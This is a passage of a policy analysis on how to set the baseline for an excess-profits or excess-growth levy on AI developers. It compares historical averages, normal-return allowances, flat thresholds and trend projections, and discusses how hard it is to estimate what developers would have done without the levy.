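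From 2023 to 2025, Czechia taxed energy companies and banks at 60 percent on profits more than 20 percent above their 2018–2021 average, according to *The excess profits during COVID-19 and their tax revenue potential* (Dubinina, Garcia-Bernardo and Janský, 2024). The government expected 85 billion koruna for 2023. Published figures for what it collected range from the finance minister's "up to five billion" to 39.1 billion, less than half the forecast. A disproportionate share came from the state-owned company ČEZ, while the private energy group EPH reportedly moved part of its trading business to Switzerland.

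Revenue from such a tax is also hard to forecast because subtracting the baseline magnifies any error in the profit forecast. If the company with the €120 million baseline earns €225 million instead of the expected €300 million, its profit is 25 percent lower but its excess profit is 42 percent lower. Forecasts would be even less reliable for AI developers, whose future profits are far less certain than those of power companies.

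### Base years for AI developers

Under the EU's 20 percent margin, a company's profits can grow by a little under 8 percent a year from 2018 to 2022 before any of the growth counts as excess. That is generous for an established energy company, but almost all of the growth would count as excess for an AI developer whose profits double each year.

Many developers would have no profit to average. Suppose a developer loses $1 billion, $2 billion, $3 billion and $4 billion in four base years and then earns $2 billion. The EU rules replace a negative average with zero, and adding 20 percent leaves it at zero. The whole $2 billion therefore counts as excess profit, and the developer owes $660 million even though it has not yet recovered the $10 billion it lost.

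An established technology company would be much better off than a new developer. If its profit averaged $60 billion in the base years, its baseline would be $72 billion. If AI then raised its profit to $75 billion, it would owe tax on $3 billion, the same as a new developer that earned $3 billion in total, although its profit had grown by $15 billion. Most of its gain from AI would be exempt because its earlier profits from search or software raised its baseline.

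One solution is to let developers carry their losses forward. Australia's tax on petroleum profits does this, and increases the carried-forward losses each year by the long-term bond rate plus five percentage points to compensate for the delay. Even without this increase, the developer in the example would owe nothing for its first five years of earning $2 billion.

Palanský and Tuinsma argue that a permanent excess profits tax cannot use past averages as its baseline. Fixed base years become less representative of normal profit over time, and moving base years start to include the years of excess profit. An average for 2022 to 2025, for instance, would treat profits from the energy crisis as normal. They therefore recommend a set return on capital, which the British law of 1918 also offered as an alternative.

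### A normal return on research and talent

A baseline set at a fixed rate of return suits industries that own expensive physical assets. According to Hebous and colleagues, at least 32 countries use excess profits taxes on oil, gas or mining, usually calculated separately for each project. The tax begins, on average, at a return of 14 percent, which is roughly what an international company would require before investing.

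An AI developer's main assets are its researchers, their knowledge and the models they have trained. These assets do not appear as capital if the company's accounts treat salaries and training runs as running costs. Suppose a developer owns $1 billion of equipment, has spent $10 billion on research, pays $3 billion a year in salaries and has $15 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit. The table shows its excess profit under four definitions of normal profit.

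| Normal profit | Baseline | Excess profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of equipment | $0.10 billion | $1.90 billion |
| 8% of equipment plus 10% of payroll | $0.38 billion | $1.62 billion |
| 10% of equipment and past research spending | $1.10 billion | $0.90 billion |
| 10% of revenue | $1.50 billion | $0.50 billion |

The definitions based on payroll and revenue come from the international tax agreement that 137 countries reached in 2021. Its global minimum tax exempts an amount initially equal to 8 percent of a company's physical assets plus 10 percent of its payroll. Another part of the agreement defines a multinational's residual profit as profit above 10 percent of its revenue. These formulas avoid having to value research, but neither measures a return to investors. The baseline rises with researchers' pay under a payroll allowance and with sales under a revenue allowance, regardless of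 how much the company invested.

Counting research as capital would be closer to the theory, but the tax office would then have to decide what failed projects are worth and how fast a trained model loses its value. Hebous and colleagues warn that companies can inflate the value of their assets to raise the allowance, and that patents and other intangibles are especially hard to value.

The rate is just as uncertain. The United States used 8 percent in 1918. Dubinina and colleagues note that Britain allowed aircraft makers 15 percent when its general rate was 6 percent, which is a precedent for treating a risky new industry more generously. But if most AI developers fail, even 15 percent would be much too low for the winner. Palanský and Tuinsma call the choice political. They propose 10 percent for a permanent tax on Czech energy companies, which would affect about one in three of them in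 ordinary years.

### Adding each firm's own growth

Dubinina and colleagues tried to repair the average earnings method instead. A company whose profits were already rising before a crisis would probably have earned more than its past average anyway, so a plain average overstates its excess. Their trend-adjusted method first fits a straight line through the company's profits from 2014 to 2019, which gives its typical growth in dollars per year. It then adds that growth to each past year's profit, once for every year between that year and 2020, and averages the six results. This simplifies to:

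baseline = average profit + 3.5 × yearly growth

The factor is 3.5 because the six base years lie on average three and a half years before 2020. If a company's profits rose steadily from $10 million in 2014 to $20 million in 2019, its average is $15 million and its yearly growth is $2 million. The baseline for 2020 is then $22 million, which is what the company would earn if the same growth continued. If it earned $30 million in 2020, its excess is $8 million, compared with $15 million if the baseline were the average alone.

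Dubinina and colleagues applied both versions to 8,292 multinationals with subsidiaries in the European Union. With the plain average, 2,526 of them made excess profits totaling $702 billion in 2020. With the trend adjustment, the number fell to 1,763 and the total fell by more than a third, to $447 billion. The adjustment can also raise a company's excess profit, because a company with declining profits gets a baseline below its own average. The largest excess profit of any single company rose from $42 billion to $47 billion.

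The method shows how far a company was above its trend, but not why. Dubinina and colleagues therefore looked for companies whose revenue was also above trend, since extra profit without extra revenue might come from a merger or another one-off event. Companies above trend on both measures accounted for $335 billion of the $447 billion. This makes a link with the pandemic more likely for those companies, but new products could also have raised their sales.

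A straight-line projection is inaccurate for a firm that grows several-fold a year. The table shows three firms that each earn $100 million in the first of six base years and grow at a constant rate through the seventh year, when the tax applies.

| Yearly growth | Profit in year 7 | Plain average baseline | Trend-adjusted baseline | Excess, plain | Excess, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $177 million | $129 million | $171 million | 27% | 3% |
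| Doubling | $6.4 billion | $1.05 billion | $3.06 billion | 84% | 52% |
| 2.5 times | $24.4 billion | $2.7 billion | $8.7 billion | 89% | 64% |

All three firms stay on their own paths, so an accurate baseline would show no excess for any of them. The adjusted method gives almost no excess for the firm that grows 10 percent a year. For the firm that doubles, it counts more than half the profit as excess, because it sets the baseline at $3.06 billion, which is less than the $3.2 billion the firm earned the year before.

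A compound growth curve would follow such firms more closely. Dubinina and colleagues used a straight line because the usual way to estimate compound growth requires logarithms, and a loss has no logarithm. But losses also distort the straight-line baseline. Suppose a developer's annual losses grow steadily from $1 billion to $6 billion over the six base years as it spends more on research. Its trend-adjusted baseline is a loss of $7 billion. If it then earns $1 billion, the formula gives an excess profit of $8 billion, and a 10 percent tax on that excess would take $800 million of the $1 billion. A minimum baseline of zero, as in the EU rules, would prevent this, but would again make the developer's entire profit excess.

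Dubinina and colleagues designed the method for a one-off tax after an unexpected event, when companies can no longer change what they did. With an annual levy, AI developers would know the formula in advance and could inflate their profits in the base years.

### Flat thresholds

A flat threshold can be applied without information about past years. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, covers companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. The bill counts receipts from AI data centers, from chips and other equipment for them, from advanced robotics, and from AI models that took at least 10^25 operations to train. Companies under common control have to add their receipts together, so a company could not get under the threshold by splitting into subsidiaries.

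The $200 million in receipts is an entry threshold rather than a baseline. A company just below it would owe no shares, while a company above it must issue new shares to the Treasury until the government owns half of the company, and must do the same with shares it issues later.

Using receipts rather than profit matters because several leading developers do not yet make a profit. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, a critical commentary, points out that the test would also cover Nvidia and Dell, which are much older businesses than OpenAI and Anthropic. Sanders has called the stock "far more valuable" than the profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. The $7 trillion in the title of his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign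 Wealth Fund*, is the estimated value of the government's shares.

Such a test is easy to administer because it uses one year's receipts, which companies already record, and requires no base years, valuation of research or forecast. The remaining disputes would be about which receipts come from AI. However, the threshold does not reflect the company's normal or expected growth. The bill requires the Treasury to adjust the figure of 10^25 operations every year as training becomes more efficient, but it leaves the $200 million unchanged. A developer with $20 million in receipts, already growing two and a half times a year, would pass $200 million within three years if it continued at that rate.

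The Windfall Clause uses a threshold that moves with the world economy. It is a proposed contract, not a tax, in which AI firms would promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, mean by this profits that a firm could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. In a longer report with the same title, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) offer an illustrative scale based on the firm's share of gross world product, the total output of all countries:

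| Firm's profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band that it donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Unlike the $200 million in the Sanders bill, the 0.1 percent is a true baseline. A firm donates only from profit above it, so it always keeps more by earning more. In the 2020 report's example, a firm makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It donates nothing from the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, or about a tenth of its profit.

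Checking the obligation requires two published numbers, the firm's profit and an estimate of world output from a body such as the World Bank. O'Keefe and colleagues would require accounts for the whole corporate group so that a firm could not avoid the clause by moving profits to an affiliate. They also consider basing the obligation on market value, which is harder to lower without upsetting shareholders, but a firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

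A windfall is defined counterfactually, as profits that a firm could not have earned without a breakthrough, and the thresholds only approximate this. On 2018 figures, the one company with profits above 0.1 percent of world output was Saudi Aramco, which earned them from oil. An AI breakthrough could also go uncharged if a small firm made it or if competition kept its profits low. The thresholds also depend on AI's own effect on the economy. In a world economy of $100 trillion, the 20 percent band starts at $1 trillion of profit. If AI doubled world output, the band would start at $2 trillion, and a developer that had helped cause the growth could earn another $1 trillion before reaching it.

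## Baselines projected from a trend

Neither the $200 million threshold in the Sanders bill nor the share of world output in the Windfall Clause rises as fast as AI companies have been growing. A trend baseline can keep pace, because the legislature makes it rise at a rate estimated from past growth:

baseline after n years = starting level × (yearly growth)^n

The worked example used a starting level of 100 units and yearly growth of 2. The hard part is estimating the growth rate, because careful analysts can get very different rates from the same records.

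### From past records to a baseline

Suppose the developer used 11, 30 and 40 units in the three years before it reached 100. An analyst would first convert these figures to base-10 logarithms, because steady percentage growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The logarithms are 1.04, 1.48, 1.60 and 2.00. The straight line that fits them best rises by 0.30 a year, and 10^0.30 is about 2, so the trend is a doubling every year. A straight line fitted to the units themselves would rise by only 28 units a year, which is too slow for a firm growing this fast.

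The analyst also has to choose how many years to include in the trend. Growth is 2 times a year over all four years, 1.83 times over the last three, and 2.5 times over the last two. The developer owes $67 in year two and $292 in year three under the three-year trend, but nothing under the two-year trend.

The charge also depends, to a lesser degree, on where the projection starts. The fitted line passes through 96 units in year one, below the 100 the developer actually used. Extending that line gives baselines of 191 and 381 units, and charges of $59 and $244. Applying the same growth rate to the actual 100 units gives the original example's charges of $50 and $225.

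A straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes a constant growth rate, and other curves may fit as well. METR says it chose constant exponential growth for its time horizon because this fitted data up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. It rejected an S-shaped curve because the data showed no slowdown, so tiny differences between measurements would have produced "wildly different asymptotes", the levels at which the curve flattens out.

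In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a more thorough comparison of eight curves on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the predictions against later models, then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the test. The main criterion was accuracy six months ahead. On the three measures where progress had sped up, two straight lines described the data best, one for earlier kinds of model and one for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

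One of the eight curves was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. If a legislature wrote a hyperbola into law as the baseline, the baseline would rise without limit as that date approached, and soon nobody would owe the levy.

The trend could be projected from the developer's own records or from the whole industry's, and the two can grow at different speeds. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, while the size of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of about 3.3 a year. If a developer's compute grew as fast as the largest data center for two years and its baseline followed global additions, about 42 percent of its compute would be above the baseline.

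### Taxing above the line or above a band

Even if the trend is right, a developer's activity will not follow it exactly, because data centers open in large steps. The biggest one had the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. Suppose a developer's trend is to double each year from 100 units, but it grows to 300 units in the first year and 400 in the second. It pays $100 for exceeding the trend of 200 units in the first year and gets no refund when it is back on trend in the second.

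The legislature could avoid this by charging only above an upper band. The standard formula for a projection's uncertainty combines the scatter of past data around the line with the uncertainty in the line's slope. For the four years of records above, the upper end of a 90 percent range is about 510 units in year two and 1,270 in year three. The developer reaches 250 and 625, so it owes nothing. It would have to grow more than fivefold in one year to owe anything, because four uneven data points are a weak basis for predicting the fifth.

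A fixed percentage margin is easier to write into law. With the EU's 20 percent margin, the baselines are 240 and 480 units and the charges are $10 and $145. But this margin does not reflect how uncertain the trend is, and it stays at 20 percent while the uncertainty grows every year.

Anthropic already uses a trend with a wide margin, although no money depends on it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the company's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026 the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, read the study's published findings as showing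 that the company had already met it. A few days later Anthropic declared the threshold met, because of what it expected from future models. Even with a margin of 100 percent, well-informed people could disagree about whether a company had crossed the threshold.

### Small differences in the rate

The table applies five growth rates to the developer in the worked example, whose activity multiplies by 2.5 each year.

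| Yearly growth of the trend | Baseline in year 2 | Charge | Baseline in year 3 | Charge | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 180 | $70 | 324 | $301 | $371 |
| 2 times | 200 | $50 | 400 | $225 | $275 |
| 2.2 times | 220 | $30 | 484 | $141 | $171 |
| 2.5 times | 250 | $0 | 625 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 times | 300 | $0 | 900 | $0 | $0 |

Raising the rate by 10 percent, from 2 to 2.2, cuts the two-year bill by 38 percent. All five rates would be plausible estimates from a short, uneven record like the one above.

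The effect also builds up over time. When a developer outgrows the trend, the share of its activity that bears the charge after n years is:

taxed share = 1 − (trend growth ÷ actual growth)^n

If the baseline doubles each year and actual growth is 2.5 times a year, the share above the baseline passes one half a little after three years. If the baseline grows 2.2 times a year instead, that takes more than five years. In both cases the levy gradually becomes more like an ordinary tax, and the trend rate chosen at the outset mainly determines how soon.

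The range of plausible rates is wider for capability. The table shows how much a time horizon would grow with doubling times of seven months and four months, both of which analysts have taken seriously.

| Months since the baseline was set | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times | 2.4 |
| 24 | 11 times | 64 times | 5.9 |
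| 36 | 35 times | 512 times | 14.5 |

If the best model starts with a horizon of one hour, the baseline two years later is either 11 or 64 hours. A model with a 40-hour horizon would be 29 hours above the first baseline and 24 hours below the second.

The gap would be larger still if the doublings were getting faster. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon grows about 400-fold in 24 months instead of 64-fold, and the formula gives an infinite horizon after 40 months. thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates "can become dramatic differences in when or how things happen".

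### What the trends have done

Three of the best-documented series in AI have changed speed since 2022, and they have not all changed in the same direction.

| Series | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | About 8 points a year before April 2024 | About 15 points a year after |
| METR's 50 percent time horizon | Doubling about every 7 months, 2019 to early 2025 | Doubling about every 3.6 months, November 2026 |
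| AI computing capacity sold per quarter | About 6 times a year in 2023 | About 2.5 times a year since 2024 |

Growth in the index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, which links the change roughly to the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024, which is probably the same break despite the different date and size. Epoch AI's separate fit for reasoning models shows the index rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

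The change in trend would have raised the tax bill under a levy on this index adopted just before the break. In April 2024 the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 127.6. At 8 points a year, the baseline for June 2026 would have been about 145. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5, or 17.6 points above the baseline. If the legislature had known the later rate of 15 points a year, the baseline would have been about 160, and the same model would have exceeded it by only 2.4 points. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the model may not have exceeded that higher baseline at all.

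METR's series shows how much a trend depends on the period and the tests used to measure it. When METR (2026) moved from 170 tasks to 228 in January, it published the doubling time for several starting years, for both the old and new task sets. The growth figures in the table are calculated from those doubling times.

| Models included | Old tasks | Growth per year | New tasks | Growth per year |
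|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times | 89 days | 17 times |

The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 57 and 35 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. This made measured progress since 2023 faster, although no model had changed. METR did not retest the models from before 2023, which is partly why the trend over the longest window did not change. METR considers the new tasks an improvement but says they measure a slightly different trend.

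*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) originally found a doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is nearly twice as fast and falls between January's estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. A developer improving at the November rate would have been far above a baseline projected from the trend since 2019, but below one projected from the trend since 2024. It would also have avoided the tax if the baseline had been set at the fast end of METR's 95 percent range for the trend since 2023, which runs from 107 to 161 days. This comparison is rough because the November figures come from a different set of tasks, but a tax office would have had no better data.

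Compute, by contrast, grew more slowly than its earlier trend. Legislators adopting a levy at the end of 2023 might reasonably have projected that year's sixfold growth forward. Two years later the baseline would have been 36 times the starting level, while actual quarterly sales were about 6 times that level, so the levy would have raised nothing. Projecting from a longer average would have narrowed the gap but still put the baseline above actual sales. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, reports growth of 3.3 times a year from a trend fitted to quarterly sales since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge.

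Epoch AI sees some evidence, though not statistically significant, that sales have slowed further. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between generations of chips, because by July Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips. If the legislature fitted its trend during such a lull, the baseline would be too low when the new chips arrived, and developers would pay for growth that came from an ordinary product cycle.

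### How forecasters have done

A legislature could ask experts to forecast growth instead of extending a trend line. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, forecast AI's progress and risks. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

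Some forecasts have instead expected progress to be too fast. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt revisited his earlier view that very fast progress was plausible that year. This might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by then, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. He estimated that the doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, so progress had sped up but was still far slower than in the fast scenario.

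According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one well-informed forecaster expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up by about a factor of two, probably mostly because of AI. His forecast was thus too low for 2026, after being too high for the previous year.

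Cotra's forecast for 2026 is useful here because she built it much as a tax office would build a baseline. In January the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Extending that trend gave somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours.

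Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours (95 percent interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. But by November the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, close to her January median. How accurate the forecast was depends on which tasks one counts and whether one includes unreleased models.

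The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, has revised its figures several times in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Their reasons included a change in METR's tasks and new models that had continued the fast growth seen since 2024. Over two years, a doubling time of 5.5 months gives 21-fold growth and one of 4 months gives 64-fold, so a baseline based on Kokotajlo's new figure would be three times as high as one based on the group's figure from three months earlier.

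At the same time, the AI Futures Project (2026) moved up its forecast of when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Events were then running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario the group had published a year earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially as developers put more into research. Because that disagreement leads to "vastly different predictions", they added two other forecasting methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on company revenue.

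By November the group had changed its view again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's Anthropic study that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the same scenario, which they called "very unexpected". The comparison with April is imperfect, because the 65 percent figure covered events in general while the five-month figure covers only AI's contribution. Still, a baseline set in April by these forecasters, who follow the data closely and publish their corrections, would have looked badly out of date by November.

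Another criticism is that forecasters have extended the wrong series. Naam compares the horizon implied by Epoch's index with the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time inside two AI companies. He estimates the company figure at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about 9 minutes for Google. The index's implied horizon is 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean that benchmarks overstate growth as well as level. A fixed ratio would not distort a trend baseline, because the growth rate would be the same.

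OpenAI's own figures show rapid progress, though on a different statistic. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of research tasks that its agents completed rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing some kinds of code, so a growth rate fitted to one kind of work could be quite wrong for another.

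### Whether expected growth should go untaxed

The main argument for a trend baseline is that it exempts expected growth. A developer that expands at the projected rate has no tax to pass on to the hospitals or software firms that use its models. The argument is strongest where others have prepared for the projected growth. An electricity utility that planned for data center demand to double can have the power lines ready in time, but if demand instead grows 2.5-fold, it may have to buy expensive power at short notice. The same may hold for schools, employers and regulators, if they plan from forecasts at all.

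But a predicted harm is still a harm. Residents whose electricity bills rise because of a data center are no better off if the data center was accurately forecast. Under the doubling trend, the developer in the worked example already pays for only part of the harm it does. If the legislature estimates the developer's growth correctly and sets the trend at 2.5, the developer pays for none of the harm, although the harm is the same.

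The exemption is even harder to defend for catastrophic risks. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Under a baseline built on that forecast, a developer that produced such a system would owe nothing unless the system arrived earlier than forecast. Many of the people who expect the fastest progress also consider it the most dangerous, so baselines built on their forecasts would exempt the growth they fear.

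The other objection is that trends can break. A levy on excess growth is meant to tax sudden accelerations, but forecasts miss them. This is not a problem at first, because the amount by which growth exceeds the forecast becomes the taxable excess. Based on Epoch's index, a levy adopted in April 2024 with the old rate of 8 points a year as its baseline would have taxed the acceleration from the start.

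If the legislature fits its trend after the break has begun, the baseline will treat some of the acceleration as normal growth. In January 2026, for example, a trend fitted to models released since 2024 had METR's horizon growing 17-fold a year. The legislature may not know that a break has begun. Cotra wrote that in January it was still unclear whether recent growth was faster than the long-run trend. Anthropic's threshold avoids this problem by taking its reference rate from a period before AI contributed much to research. A legislature could do the same, but the excess over the baseline would then grow every year that progress stayed fast. If progress ran at 15 points a year and the baseline rose by 8, the excess would grow by 7 points a year. The levy would gradually become a tax on most recent progress. People who want to slow AI down may welcome that, but it gives up the exemption for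 expected growth.

A break in the other direction leaves the government without revenue, as the slowdown in sales of computing capacity after 2023 would have done.

A legislature could limit the damage from a bad forecast by charging a low rate on every unit and a higher one above the trend. Suppose the developer in the worked example pays 20 cents on all its units and another 80 cents on those above the doubling trend. It owes $90 in year two and $305 in year three. It still pays $1 on each unit above the trend, but a mistake in the trend costs the government less. If the legislature had wrongly projected threefold growth, the developer would still owe $50 and $125, while it would owe nothing under a levy that applied only above the trend.

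## Estimating the untaxed path once the levy is in force

The trends in the previous section all come from years when AI developers paid no levy. After enactment, each new measurement of a developer's compute or revenue includes any effect of the levy, so the path the developer would have followed without it no longer appears in the data. A legislature still needs that path to revise a trend baseline, as does anyone who wants to know whether the levy works.

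### Two unknowns in one measurement

Suppose the levy slows the developer in the worked example from 2.5-fold to 2.2-fold yearly growth, so that it reaches 220 units in year two. The tax office sees only the 220. That figure is equally consistent with an untaxed path of 250 units and a levy that cut activity by 12 percent, an untaxed path of 220 and a levy with no effect, or an untaxed path of 300 and a cut of 27 percent.

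Re-estimating the trend from newer data makes the problem worse. The office projects each year in the table from the growth between the two years before it.

| Year | Untaxed path | Actual activity | Trend re-estimated from actual activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 250 | 220 | – |
| 3 | 625 | 484 | 484 |
| 4 | 1,563 | 1,065 | 1,065 |

By year four the levy has cut activity by about a third. But the developer is exactly on the re-estimated trend, so the office would conclude that the levy had no effect. The baseline has also become stricter, although nobody decided to tighten it. If the legislature meant to exempt growth of 2.5 times a year and the developer returned to that rate in year four, it would reach 1,210 units and owe the charge on 145 of them.

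Using the pre-levy trend as the permanent baseline would keep the levy's effect out of it, but any error in that trend would grow every year.

Even the last years before the levy may be misleading, because firms can see it coming. Suppose the developer used 40 units in the year before year one and, without a levy, would use 100 in year one and 250 in year two. Because the levy is due to start in year two, the developer moves 25 units of training work from year two to year one, so it uses 125 units and then 225. The office projects 391 units for year two from the growth between 40 and 125, and credits the levy with a reduction of 166, although the developer's total over the two years is the same 350 units it would have used anyway.

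Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern estimated under one policy may not hold after the policy changes, because people revise their plans.

Other events also affect growth while a levy is in force. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. If Congress had enacted a levy that month and progress had slowed afterwards, the industry's own figures could not have shown how much of the slowdown was voluntary.

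One way around the missing data is to calculate the untaxed path from how strongly firms respond to prices:

untaxed activity = actual activity × (1 + cost increase)^elasticity

The elasticity is roughly the percentage by which a firm cuts its activity when the cost rises by 1 percent. If the levy raises the developer's cost per unit by 10 percent, the 220 units correspond to an untaxed level of about 231 with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 266 with an elasticity of 2. To estimate the elasticity, the office would need data on how developers responded to an earlier change in cost. But chip prices, investment and the technology all changed together in the years it would have to use, which makes the effect of cost hard to isolate.

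### Comparing taxed and untaxed developers

The usual method, called difference-in-differences, is to find firms that do not pay the tax and assume that, without it, the taxed firm would have changed as they did. If an untaxed developer grows 2.5-fold, from 50 units to 125, the office infers that the taxed developer would have grown from 100 to 250. Since it reached only 220, the office attributes the 30-unit shortfall to the levy.

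The method assumes that the two firms would have moved in parallel without the tax, but AI developers have not moved in parallel so far. Responding to METR's study of Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist broke Epoch AI's capabilities index down by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025.

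If OpenAI is the comparison for a levy on Anthropic alone, a levy with no effect can appear to slow or speed up Anthropic's progress, depending on when it began. Suppose OpenAI's pace rose from 8 index points a year to 16 in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from 10 to 20 about a year later. If the levy began in mid-2024, OpenAI's pace doubled while Anthropic's stayed at 10, and the comparison would wrongly imply that the levy halved Anthropic's progress. If it began in late 2025, Anthropic's pace doubled while OpenAI's stayed at 16, and the levy would appear to have doubled Anthropic's progress.

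A second difficulty is that the levy also affects developers who do not pay it. Developers learn from one another's published research, hire one another's staff and train models on the outputs of stronger ones. If the taxed developer leads the field, its rivals have less to learn from when it slows down. Suppose an untaxed follower that would have grown 2.5-fold grows only 2.35-fold because of this slowdown. The office then estimates that the taxed developer would have reached 235 units without the levy, instead of 250, and measures only half of the levy's true effect.

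Customers and computing work can also move to untaxed developers, which biases the result the other way. Suppose the taxed developer again loses 30 units, and 20 of them go to an untaxed competitor of the same size, which reaches 270 units instead of 250. The office now measures an effect of 50 units, although the taxed developer lost 30 and the world's total fell by only 10. Copying and displacement probably happen together, and the net error could be in either direction.

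Work may also move abroad within the same company. A developer can rent computing power in another country and have its researchers there start the training runs, which reduces taxed activity at home but leaves the company's total unchanged. An office that counted only domestic units would report a large effect. Counting the whole group's units would show that the total had not changed, provided that the foreign affiliate's records were as good as the domestic ones.

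A federal levy in the United States would also leave few untaxed developers for comparison, because it would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other leading American firms. The untaxed firms would be either small firms below a threshold or foreign firms, mostly Chinese, which have different chip supplies and governments. Comparing firms just above a threshold with firms just below it is a sound method when there are thousands of firms near the threshold. Here it would show how a firm with about $200 million in receipts responds, which is little guide to how a developer a hundred times that size would respond.

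### Blending several firms into one

When no single firm is a good match, researchers may construct one. The technique, called synthetic control, gives each untaxed firm a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one, and chooses them so that the weighted average tracks the taxed firm before the tax:

estimated untaxed path = (weight A × firm A) + (weight B × firm B) + …

Suppose firm A used 20 units and then 60 in the two years before the levy, and firm B used 60 and then 140. An equal blend of the two gives 40 and 100, matching the developer's use in the example. If A then uses 170 units and B uses 330, the blend is 250, and the developer's 220 is 30 below it.

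The method needs many untreated cases to draw on. In its best-known application, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) estimated the effect of California's 1988 tobacco control program on cigarette sales by comparing California with a blend of other American states, chosen from a pool of 38. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, they repeated the procedure on each of the other states as if it had adopted the program. If California's gap is the largest of the 39, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 39, or 2.6 percent.

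A permutation test that compares one taxed developer with four untaxed ones cannot produce a p-value below 1 in 5, or 20 percent, however large the levy's effect. Reaching the customary 5 percent standard would take at least 19 untaxed developers.

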